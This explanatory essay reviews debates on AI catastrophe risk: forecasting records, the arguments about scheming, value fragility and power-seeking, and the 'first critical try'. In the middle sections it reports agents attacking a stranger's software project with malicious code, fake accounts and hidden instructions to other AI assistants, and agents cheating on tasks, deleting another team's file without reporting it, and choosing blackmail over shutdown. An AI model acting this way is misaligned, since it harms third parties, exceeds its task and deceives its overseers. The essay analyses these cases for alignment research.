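Experts did worse than superforecasters on some other subjects. They expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would be capturing 60 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air, while superforecasters predicted 32 times the actual amount. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did on both of these questions and on AI. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate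 for green technology, which helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

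The organisers had hoped to learn whether the most accurate people were more or less worried about the long run, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. This is weaker evidence that accuracy is irrelevant than it may seem, because nearly all the participants were skilled and the groups differed little in accuracy. A study of basketball players who are all about two metres tall might likewise find that height has little to do with scoring. For now, though, nobody can use these results to claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

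### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, in which panelists forecast when AI would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups thought this was 80% likely to happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Superforecasters had previously expected slower progress than the experts, but no longer did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their expectations of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts had.

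Even so, AI progress soon came close to the panel's forecasts. In April 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. The median forecasts from experts and superforecasters were about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at just over three hours.

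Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern across 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of those. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was more optimistic than most about AI's abilities, but he had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

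Two of Carlsmith's most worried reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, do well in Todd's comparison. Both helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely rapid, and Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described.

Superforecasters take some dangers from AI seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in the panel's ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%.

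The panel also gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The table below shows the experts' medians and figures from a new source, AI models.

| Who is forecasting | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
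| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate of 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has advanced faster than almost anyone expected. The two groups are different people, so the gap shows how much a measure of expert opinion can depend on whom the organisers invite. It doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

### AI forecasters

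The last row of the table comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026. It takes the median of forecasts from four leading models, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a short explanation with its probabilities (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

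These figures are worth taking seriously because AI models have become good forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. That model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

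Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters mostly worked alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions involve large amounts of data, which suits AI. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human scores age, and has planned a new round with superforecasters. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) puts the best human forecasters still slightly ahead in July and parity about six months away.

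Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably done better than copying that price. The 527 included the leading AI system and the superforecasters. A review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, concludes that nobody has yet tested claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out luck or leaked answers.

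Even if AI models now forecast as well as the best people, they do so on the same kind of question, one that is answered fairly soon. They are also not an independent source on AI catastrophe. They learned from human writing, including the arguments and surveys that the human forecasters read, so the models' 12.3% is not separate evidence for a reader who has already taken the experts' 5% into account. And if AI systems do turn out to have hidden aims, we would also have to distrust their estimates of the danger from AI.

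### Forecasting ability and forecasting danger

The surprises since 2022 were mostly about how soon AI could do something. None of the four AI results tested whether training produces unintended goals or whether a system would hide them. Winning a gold medal in mathematics, for example, doesn't show whether a system has the goals its developers intended. Superforecasters could have underestimated AI's abilities and still be right about how it will behave.

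Their mistakes do matter for any step in an argument that depends on AI capability. The effect is small for Carlsmith's first premise, that dangerous kinds of AI become feasible by 2070. Superforecasters had already given it 80%, so raising that to 100% would increase their total by only a quarter. Faster progress could also make the later steps more likely by leaving people less time to prepare. The experts in the ninth wave thought so, since their estimate of the risk of catastrophe for 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. But a catastrophe in that survey could come from terrorists using AI or from an accident, so the increase does not measure how much harder alignment becomes.

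A survey after the 2022 tournament asked forecasters how likely human extinction would be by 2100, assuming human-level AI by 2070. The median among superforecasters who answered was 1%, up from their earlier 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. For AI experts, the median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar describes this as superforecasters more than quadrupling their forecasts, but the question Hadshar quotes didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. In the main tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so the apparent increase might come entirely from the wording.

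If superforecasters underestimated AI progress because they assume that the world changes slowly, and if the same assumption keeps their estimates of catastrophe low, then their error about progress is some reason to doubt those estimates. The adversarial collaboration supports this connection, since the sceptics there did rely on that assumption. However, the assumption also brought superforecasters closer to the truth about hydrogen and carbon capture, so it still deserves some trust for AI, though less than before.

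Waiting for the outcome will not do much to settle whose forecast was right, either. Suppose a reader in 2022 thought that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% were equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by 2100. If humanity is still here in 2100, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which would raise her confidence in them from 50% to only 51%. If she compared the sceptics' 0.12% with the worried group's 20% in the same way, a century without an existential catastrophe would raise her confidence in the sceptics to only about 56%. Demonstrating calibration takes many forecasts, such as forecasts of hundreds of elections, and the first encounter with AI more capable than people can happen only once.

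### Deferring to superforecasters

People who want to defer to superforecasters can point to their record of repeated accuracy on unfamiliar subjects, which few AI experts have. Superforecasters also had no particular reason to take an interest in AI, while the experts in the tournament often came from a movement that was already worried about it, and about half of the experts dropped out. Someone who has built a career on preventing a catastrophe may find it hard to conclude that it is very unlikely. Superforecasters also change their minds when the evidence changes, as their new AI timelines show. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent far longer on the subject than the worried group did and still were not persuaded, so their doubts are hard to explain as ignorance of the arguments.

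However, superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that were resolved within a year or two. Karger pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that most of what we know about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer is between 20% and 80%. Nobody has shown that people who can tell 40% from 60% can also tell 0.1% from 3%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did no better than a formula that predicts no change, which would miss every unprecedented catastrophe. They have also made large mistakes about AI lately, nearly all in the same direction. Experts have been wrong in that direction too, but by less.

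A reader can combine the two groups' estimates, weighting each by her confidence in it. If she gives 90% weight to the sceptics' 0.12% and 10% to the worried group's 20%, her own estimate should be about 2.1%. That is about 18 times the sceptics' figure, even though she trusts their forecast far more.

The two sides also agree more about what to do than about how large the risk is. When superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought even a 1% risk was high.

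None of these estimates is a forecast of how hard alignment is. A forecaster may give a low probability of extinction because they expect alignment to succeed, or because they expect people to notice a failure, contain it or survive it, as the superforecasters did in their answers on Carlsmith's premises.

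## Claims about the goals that training produces

How hard alignment is depends partly on what goals training produces in a system. Some well-known arguments for pessimism are that human values are too fragile to instil, that trained systems will scheme, and that capable agents will seek power. Critics claim to have found a serious flaw in each.

### Fragile values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that unless something with a detailed copy of human values shapes the future, it will contain almost nothing worth having. The argument goes roughly like this:

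1. Human values have many parts, and no short formula captures them.
2. Some parts matter so much that leaving out just one would ruin a future shaped by a powerful system.
3. Developers will probably leave out or distort some part when they give a system its goals.
4. So a powerful system will probably create a future that people would find worthless, even if most of its values are right.

A system with every human value except our dislike of boredom might work out the best experience anyone could have and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

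In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models had weakened the third step. In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. When a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, the machine gets her out by blowing up the building. GPT-4 could easily explain what was wrong with that plan, and Barnett thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can. He concluded that describing human values to a machine had turned out easier than researchers at MIRI expected, and that this should make them more optimistic.

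Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent system to understand what people value, and that the difficulty was making it care. A con artist may know exactly what his victim wants without wanting her to have it. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made the same point in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*.

Barnett claimed that people now had a description of human values they could use, not that GPT-4 cared about those values. For example, they could have one model score another's behaviour during training. The scoring model would have to stay accurate even when a system searches for high scores, though. If it badly overrates one plan in 10,000, few people will notice in ordinary use. But a system that searches a million plans for the best score will find about 100 overrated ones, and may well pick one of them.

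How much GPT-4 should change a reader's mind depends on which claim she had accepted. Suppose she thought it 50% likely that human values are too complex to describe to a machine. Suppose she also thought that a model with GPT-4's judgement was 20% likely if this claim was true and 80% likely if it was false. After seeing GPT-4, she should lower her credence in the claim to 20%. But her credence that training will fail to make systems care about human values should hardly change, because a system that understood those values without caring about them would have answered questions about them just as well.

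If Barnett is right, the remaining worry is about training rather than the complexity of values. The conclusion also does not follow merely from a system's values being incomplete. A system could be safe if it did the task people gave it, stayed within their limits, and stopped when told to. Training would then have to instil far less than everything that makes a future worth having. A missing value ruins the future only if the system has enough power to shape all of it and nobody can correct the mistake, as on a first critical try.

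### Counting schemers

Carlsmith examined the case for scheming in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer in his sense understands that it is in training, has goals that reach beyond the training task, and scores well because this will help it gain power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers has four steps:

1. Training rewards behaviour, so it can't directly tell apart two goals that lead to equally good scores.
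2. The intended goal leads to good scores. So does almost any long-term goal, if the system understands that developers will change it when it scores badly.
3. There are far more long-term goals of this kind than goals close to the intended one.
4. So training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith preferred a looser version of this argument, in which the many ways of being a schemer are a reason to take scheming seriously unless something rules it out. He did not rely on the strict version, because we don't know that training picks goals in proportion to their number. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

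The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar counting would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise to new data. Suppose a network has learned to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, and we show it 20 new ones. There are about a million ways to label 20 photographs, and only 211 get at least 18 right. If training chose at random among all the rules that fit the old photographs, the network would have about a 0.02% chance of doing that well. Real networks do it routinely, so training must strongly favour some rules over others. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

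Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that the prediction fails because it is based on counting the rules a network could learn, rather than the settings of the network that produce each rule. A setting is one choice of values for the long list of numbers that make up the network, which training adjusts. A simple rule fixes only some of these numbers and leaves the rest free to vary, so very many settings produce it. Memorising every photograph separately fixes nearly all of them, so few settings do that. If we count settings, we correctly predict that networks will generalise.

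Counting settings doesn't guarantee that schemers will be in the majority. Each extra yes-or-no choice a rule requires halves the number of settings that produce it, so ten extra choices divide that number by about 1,000. Suppose there are 1,000 goals a schemer could have for every intended goal. If scheming requires ten more choices, perhaps because a schemer has to work out how to hide its aims, schemers and models with the intended goal are about equally common. If it requires ten fewer, because a schemer's goal doesn't have to match anything in particular, schemers outnumber the others by about a million to one. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

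Someone might start with a 10% probability of scheming and reach Carlsmith's 25% by giving the counting argument a likelihood ratio of 3. If the argument is worthless, she should go back to 10%. Dropping to 0.1% would take further evidence, about 110 times as likely if scheming doesn't happen as if it does. Other routes to scheming also remain. Carlsmith describes one in which training gives a system an ambitious long-term goal before the system understands its situation, and the system later performs well in training to protect that goal.

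### Power as a means to most goals

MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) contains a recent version of the argument from instrumental convergence. In outline:

1. AI systems that can carry out long, complex tasks will behave as if they have goals, because they will have to plan and get round obstacles.
2. Developers don't know how to give them exactly the right goals.
3. For most goals, it helps to have more resources and to eliminate anyone who might interfere.
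4. So capable systems will probably take resources from people and eliminate those who threaten their plans.

Critics have mostly attacked the inference from claims about "most goals" to claims about the goals of real systems. Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out that the power-seeking theorems are about agents that perfectly maximise a reward. Training doesn't produce such agents. It uses reward to adjust a network, so a system rewarded for helpful answers need not want reward, or anything beyond the conversation. Turner remained worried about people deliberately turning models into agents and giving them large projects.

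Bales and colleagues credit a similar objection to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Safety depends on whether power helps with the goals future systems actually have, and people's intentions and training methods will limit those goals. Critics of the argument sometimes overlook this too. Gallow's negative results about instrumental convergence, for example, assume that a system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. A system might also seek one form of power but not another. It might want money but avoid improving itself, because it couldn't control its successor's goals.

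*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* calls this kind of mistake "diagnostic dilution." You make it when you replace what you know with a weaker fact that follows from it. For example, the number of children a stranger has is a whole number that fits in 32 bits of computer memory, and more than 99.9% of such numbers are above a million. If you conclude that the stranger probably has more than a million children, you have ignored the fact that you are counting children.

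We want P(C|A), the probability of C given everything we know, A. If A implies B, then P(C|A and B) equals P(C|A), but P(C|B) may be very different. For example, if we know only that someone can prescribe medicines, we might conclude that they can probably prescribe the diabetes drug Ozempic. That conclusion is sound if the person is a doctor but wrong if the person is a vet.

The post then considers an AI system that builds football stadiums. It would have to deal with unreliable suppliers and planning disputes, so it would look goal-directed. *The Problem* goes on to reason about goal-directed systems in general, many of which would benefit from eliminating threats. But if we imagine the stadium builder's work in the same detail as before, nothing in it requires the system to eliminate anyone.

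Commenters replied that people already know how to build stadiums and can check the results, which may not be true of a task like ending all disease. One added that a system told to maximise a stadium's income indefinitely would benefit from taking over the economy.

Another commenter calculated how unusual systems that do long tasks would have to be for the lost information to matter. If all of them are goal-directed, then

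P(long tasks | goal-directed) ≤ P(safe | goal-directed) / P(safe | long tasks).

If only 1% of goal-directed systems are safe, but 50% of systems that do long tasks are, then systems that do long tasks can make up at most 2% of all goal-directed systems. The commenter found this implausible because systems that do long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed systems. The post's author replied that the 1% comes from a vague count of every imaginable agent, and that systems that do any particular set of tasks would be a tiny share of those agents.

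The author is right that we can't apply a figure for all imaginable agents to the systems companies build. This doesn't show that those systems will be safe, and the post describes ways to repair the argument. For example, a system that has to operate under attack, such as in a war, would need to deal with threats. A capable system that shows some signs of goal-directedness might also develop the others as it generalises.

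The post finds weak evidence both for and against that last idea. In experiments by Anthropic, models instructed to put their goal above everything else sometimes chose blackmail over being switched off. On the other hand, although coding assistants sometimes cheat to pass a test, the author had never seen one talk a user into setting an easier task, which would serve the same goal.

### Premises in common

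The three arguments are connected. The scheming argument relies on a step in the power argument, because a schemer cooperates in training only if keeping its goals and gaining influence will help it later. The power argument depends on some reason to expect developers to fail to instil the right goals, and the fragility of values would be one such reason.

All three also assume that training gives a system stable goals that it pursues in new situations. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are better at complex tasks, and that developers may therefore build them deliberately or training may produce them anyway.

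The more doubtful shared premise is that training limits these goals so loosely that we can predict them from how common each kind of goal is among all possible goals. Few possible goals match human values, many would lead a system to scheme, and most make power useful. If training is much more selective than the premise assumes, all three arguments become much weaker. Because they share this premise, a reader who gives it a 50% chance can't get a combined likelihood ratio above 2 from all three. Experiments on real systems can add a different kind of evidence, because they test how trained systems behave without assuming anything about the range of possible goals.

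### An attack on a stranger's project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

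In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking in every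 run, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This fits Yudkowsky's reply to Barnett well, because the model could describe what was wrong with the attack and carried it out anyway. But all of these runs were hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence about whether the gap between answers and actions extends to other kinds of work.

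Mythos 5 often justified the attack by writing that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether he was real, it cited a file showing that he used an AI coding assistant, as many real developers do. In 12% it treated the 2026 date as a sign of an artificial world. Every invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. They suspect that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but they didn't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to confirm this.

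None of this looks much like scheming, since a schemer would try to behave well in a test. The fake accounts were power-seeking in the narrow sense that they gave the model influence nobody intended it to have. But they served a short task that its testers had set, and nothing in the attack suggests that the model had a long-term goal of its own. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that intended goals are hard to instil than it is for the counting argument.

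### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
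| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |

Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release, so the data don't support a general claim that newer models attack less.

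A low rate can also have different causes. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to run into them. A more capable model with the same dispositions might get past those obstacles, so GPT-5.5's 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Even Opus 5.5's 0% comes from only 300 runs. If a model's true attack rate were 0.3% and the runs were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of completing 300 runs without an attack.

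The newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, but attacks 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, testers will see attacks in only 1% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

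GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be misleading in the other direction. In 89% of runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. The attacks still went beyond its instructions. Because Mythos 5 had described a real person as simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that nothing around it is real.

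Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence against scheming in particular, because a schemer would avoid detectable sabotage if it could. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models and found no confirmed cases of sabotage of safety research. If such tests would catch a schemer 10% of the time, a clean result should lower a 25% credence that a model is scheming to only about 23%.

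The results point to two dangers with more capable systems, which could overcome the obstacles that stopped some of these models and could be better at recognising tests. But the fall from 60% to 1% or less shows that a developer's newer models can attack much less often in the same test, whatever the reason.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on everyday tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

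GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 62.8%. Gray Swan found rates of 8.0% and 18.6% for two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

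The highest of these rates is almost 80 times the lowest. We would not expect such a large gap if modern training always produced systems that exploit whatever earns a high score. Some companies have evidently found ways to make cheating rare, at least on tasks like these. Some of the most capable models cheat least, which is evidence against the view that greater capability must bring more cheating.

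A drop in cheating on a test is weaker evidence about a model's goals than about its behaviour. A model can stop cheating because it cares about doing the job properly, or because training taught it to avoid the kinds of cheating that developers look for. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes it harder for a model to do well by memorising the answers, but developers can still train against similar shortcuts. Opus 5.5 delivered no attacks in AISI's simulations but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so good behaviour in one test doesn't guarantee it in another.

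More capable systems could cheat less often and still do more damage. An agent that cheated on 0.8% of a million similar tasks would cheat 8,000 times. The Decoder reports that AISI warns harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find more damaging methods that are harder to detect. There is also some evidence that cheating spreads to other behaviour. InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

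### Good goals by default

Arguments that training will produce good goals by default have similar gaps. One such argument is that language models already understand human values, so more capable models will act on them. Understanding helps, because a system can't follow a value it doesn't understand. But Mythos 5 attacked a person while correctly answering whether the attack would harm him, so a model that understands a value won't necessarily act on it.

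Another argument is that networks generalise well, so a system that behaves well in training will behave well elsewhere. Belrose and Pope's example of generalisation is good evidence against counting all the rules that fit the data. But the photographs used to test a network are usually similar to those in its training data. The system that learned to collect shields did well in training, but it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. A schemer and a well-meaning system could both generalise perfectly to situations like those in training, and behave differently only when the schemer had a real chance to take power.

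Some optimists expect intelligence itself to improve a system's goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, for example, argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and seek rational and ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without changing in this way. Their reply removes some support for optimism, but it doesn't show that AI systems will resemble those people.

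The commercial argument is that companies have a strong incentive to sell systems that do what customers want. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle but doubt that good intentions are enough if misaligned behaviour is hard to foresee. Gray Swan's results support both points. Companies can greatly reduce cheating, but the rates varied widely among companies that all had an incentive to reduce it.

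Optimists can also make the mistake of diagnostic dilution. Someone might reason that AI is a technology and people have learned to use most technologies safely, so they will probably learn to use AI safely. This reasoning leaves out what worries pessimists, that a capable AI system could make its own plans and act on them.

Several of these arguments also assume that a system's behaviour where people can safely observe it will carry over to places where they can't. Relying on the same premise limits their combined force, just as a shared premise does for the pessimists' arguments. Tests can check this premise only when a model has no reason to behave differently for the testers. The July incident was therefore informative, since AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and the model had access to real people.

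## Claims that mistakes cannot be corrected in time

People get most new technologies wrong at first, then notice the faults and fix them. If they can do the same with AI, training that sometimes gives systems the wrong goals might do only limited harm. Yudkowsky argues that trial and error will stop working once AI systems are strong enough to prevent anyone from correcting them. He calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try".

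### The first critical try

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect a catastrophe, and he and Soares developed it in their 2025 book. It has five main steps:

1. Somebody will build AI systems that could kill everyone if they tried.
2. If such a system is misaligned, the failure is permanent, and nobody gets to learn from it.
3. So developers can safely test and correct their alignment methods only on weaker systems.
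4. The strong systems will differ from the weak ones in ways that affect whether those methods work.
5. Unless people understand AI far better than they do now, methods that worked on weak systems will probably fail on the first strong one.

In support of the first step, Yudkowsky writes that one cautious developer can't prevent this for long. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

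He sets a very low standard for alignment. He would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argues that the problem is unforgiving, so someone could accept the first three steps and still think alignment is easy enough to get right the first time.

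The fourth step therefore matters a great deal. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country. You could test him first by making him pretend dictator of a town. But he might behave well there only because the townspeople can still beat him up, so you would learn little about what he would do with an army. Developers could similarly trick a weak AI system into thinking it could take over, and train it not to. But a system that can be fooled by fake weapons differs from the later system that will be able to recognise real ones.

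The means of correcting mistakes can also break. In *Irretrievability* (2026), Yudkowsky describes NASA's Viking 1 lander, which could receive new software by radio after it reached Mars. In 1982 engineers sent an update for its battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake.

By then, though, Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years, so its engineers had got a great deal right without being able to visit it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this sometimes happens, but say that it takes a solid understanding of the machine and that AI researchers don't have one.

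Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Maginot Line, the forts that France built along its borders before the Second World War. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the forts had a gap, and France had no second chance. But Germany also had only one try, and it succeeded. A misaligned AI system might also get only one try at taking over, if people shut it down after a failed attempt. Having only one try doesn't make failure likely without further reasons, which have to come from the last two steps.

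### What the critics accept

Christiano replied later in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

*AGI Ruin* says that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky complained in 2026 that critics keep misreading him on this point. So both sides accept that there will be a first critical try, if anyone builds such a system, and that earlier work will teach developers something. They disagree about how much of what developers learn will still apply on that first try.

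Christiano expects a lot of it to apply. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, and companies will probably keep training their systems as capability rises, instead of making one drastic leap. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligent AI will first appear after systems have started to deceive their developers. Christiano answers that this barely affects the overall odds, because people who fail to solve deception have already lost, and those who solve it can study the other problems. This is an application of the chain rule, since the chance of solving the later problems is conditional on somebody having solved deception.

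Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the legal affairs site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The questions are how hard it is to align a superintelligent AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. On the first, the book compares alignment to designing space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, but Kraus points out that comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. On the second, companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could watch the powerful ones for signs of malice. On the third, job losses, scams or attacks involving AI might alarm the public and lead governments to act.

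Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If a catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three questions, the three probabilities would have to average about 99.8% for the combined probability to reach 99.5%. Some arguments justify probabilities that high, but comparisons with other technologies can't justify them on their own.

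### Weak systems and strong ones

Kraus also asks why there should be a sharp divide between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to cause a permanent disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think their argument doesn't require one, because even if the change is gradual, failures stop being survivable at some point, and alignment methods have to work beyond that point.

In the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia because few of the countless differences between the two places affect it. Another replied that gaining the ability to win would matter to an AI system, because only then would it have a reason to turn on people.

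That is a good reason to distrust the comparison, since machines don't behave well in America in order to reach Australia. But it applies mainly to systems that already want to take over and are waiting for a chance, so this part of the argument depends on the case for expecting schemers. A reader who thinks scheming is unlikely should worry less about the change in incentives, but should still worry about unfamiliar options. A system with no hidden plan could respond badly to a choice it never met in training, as the system that kept collecting shields did.

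An alignment researcher in the same debate thought people would probably see failures beforehand. Companies are already giving models longer and longer tasks, and to give no warning, the models would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought people might "explain away" the failures they saw, in which case humanity would have had many chances and missed them all. A commenter objected that fixing earlier failures improves alignment methods, but their final test comes only once, on a system that could actually take over.

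### Two dozen things that must go right

The blogger Zack Davis explored this disagreement in a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir supposes that two dozen things change when AI systems become too strong to correct, and argues that even if developers foresee eighteen of them, some of their solutions will fail the first time, and they will have prepared nothing for the other six.

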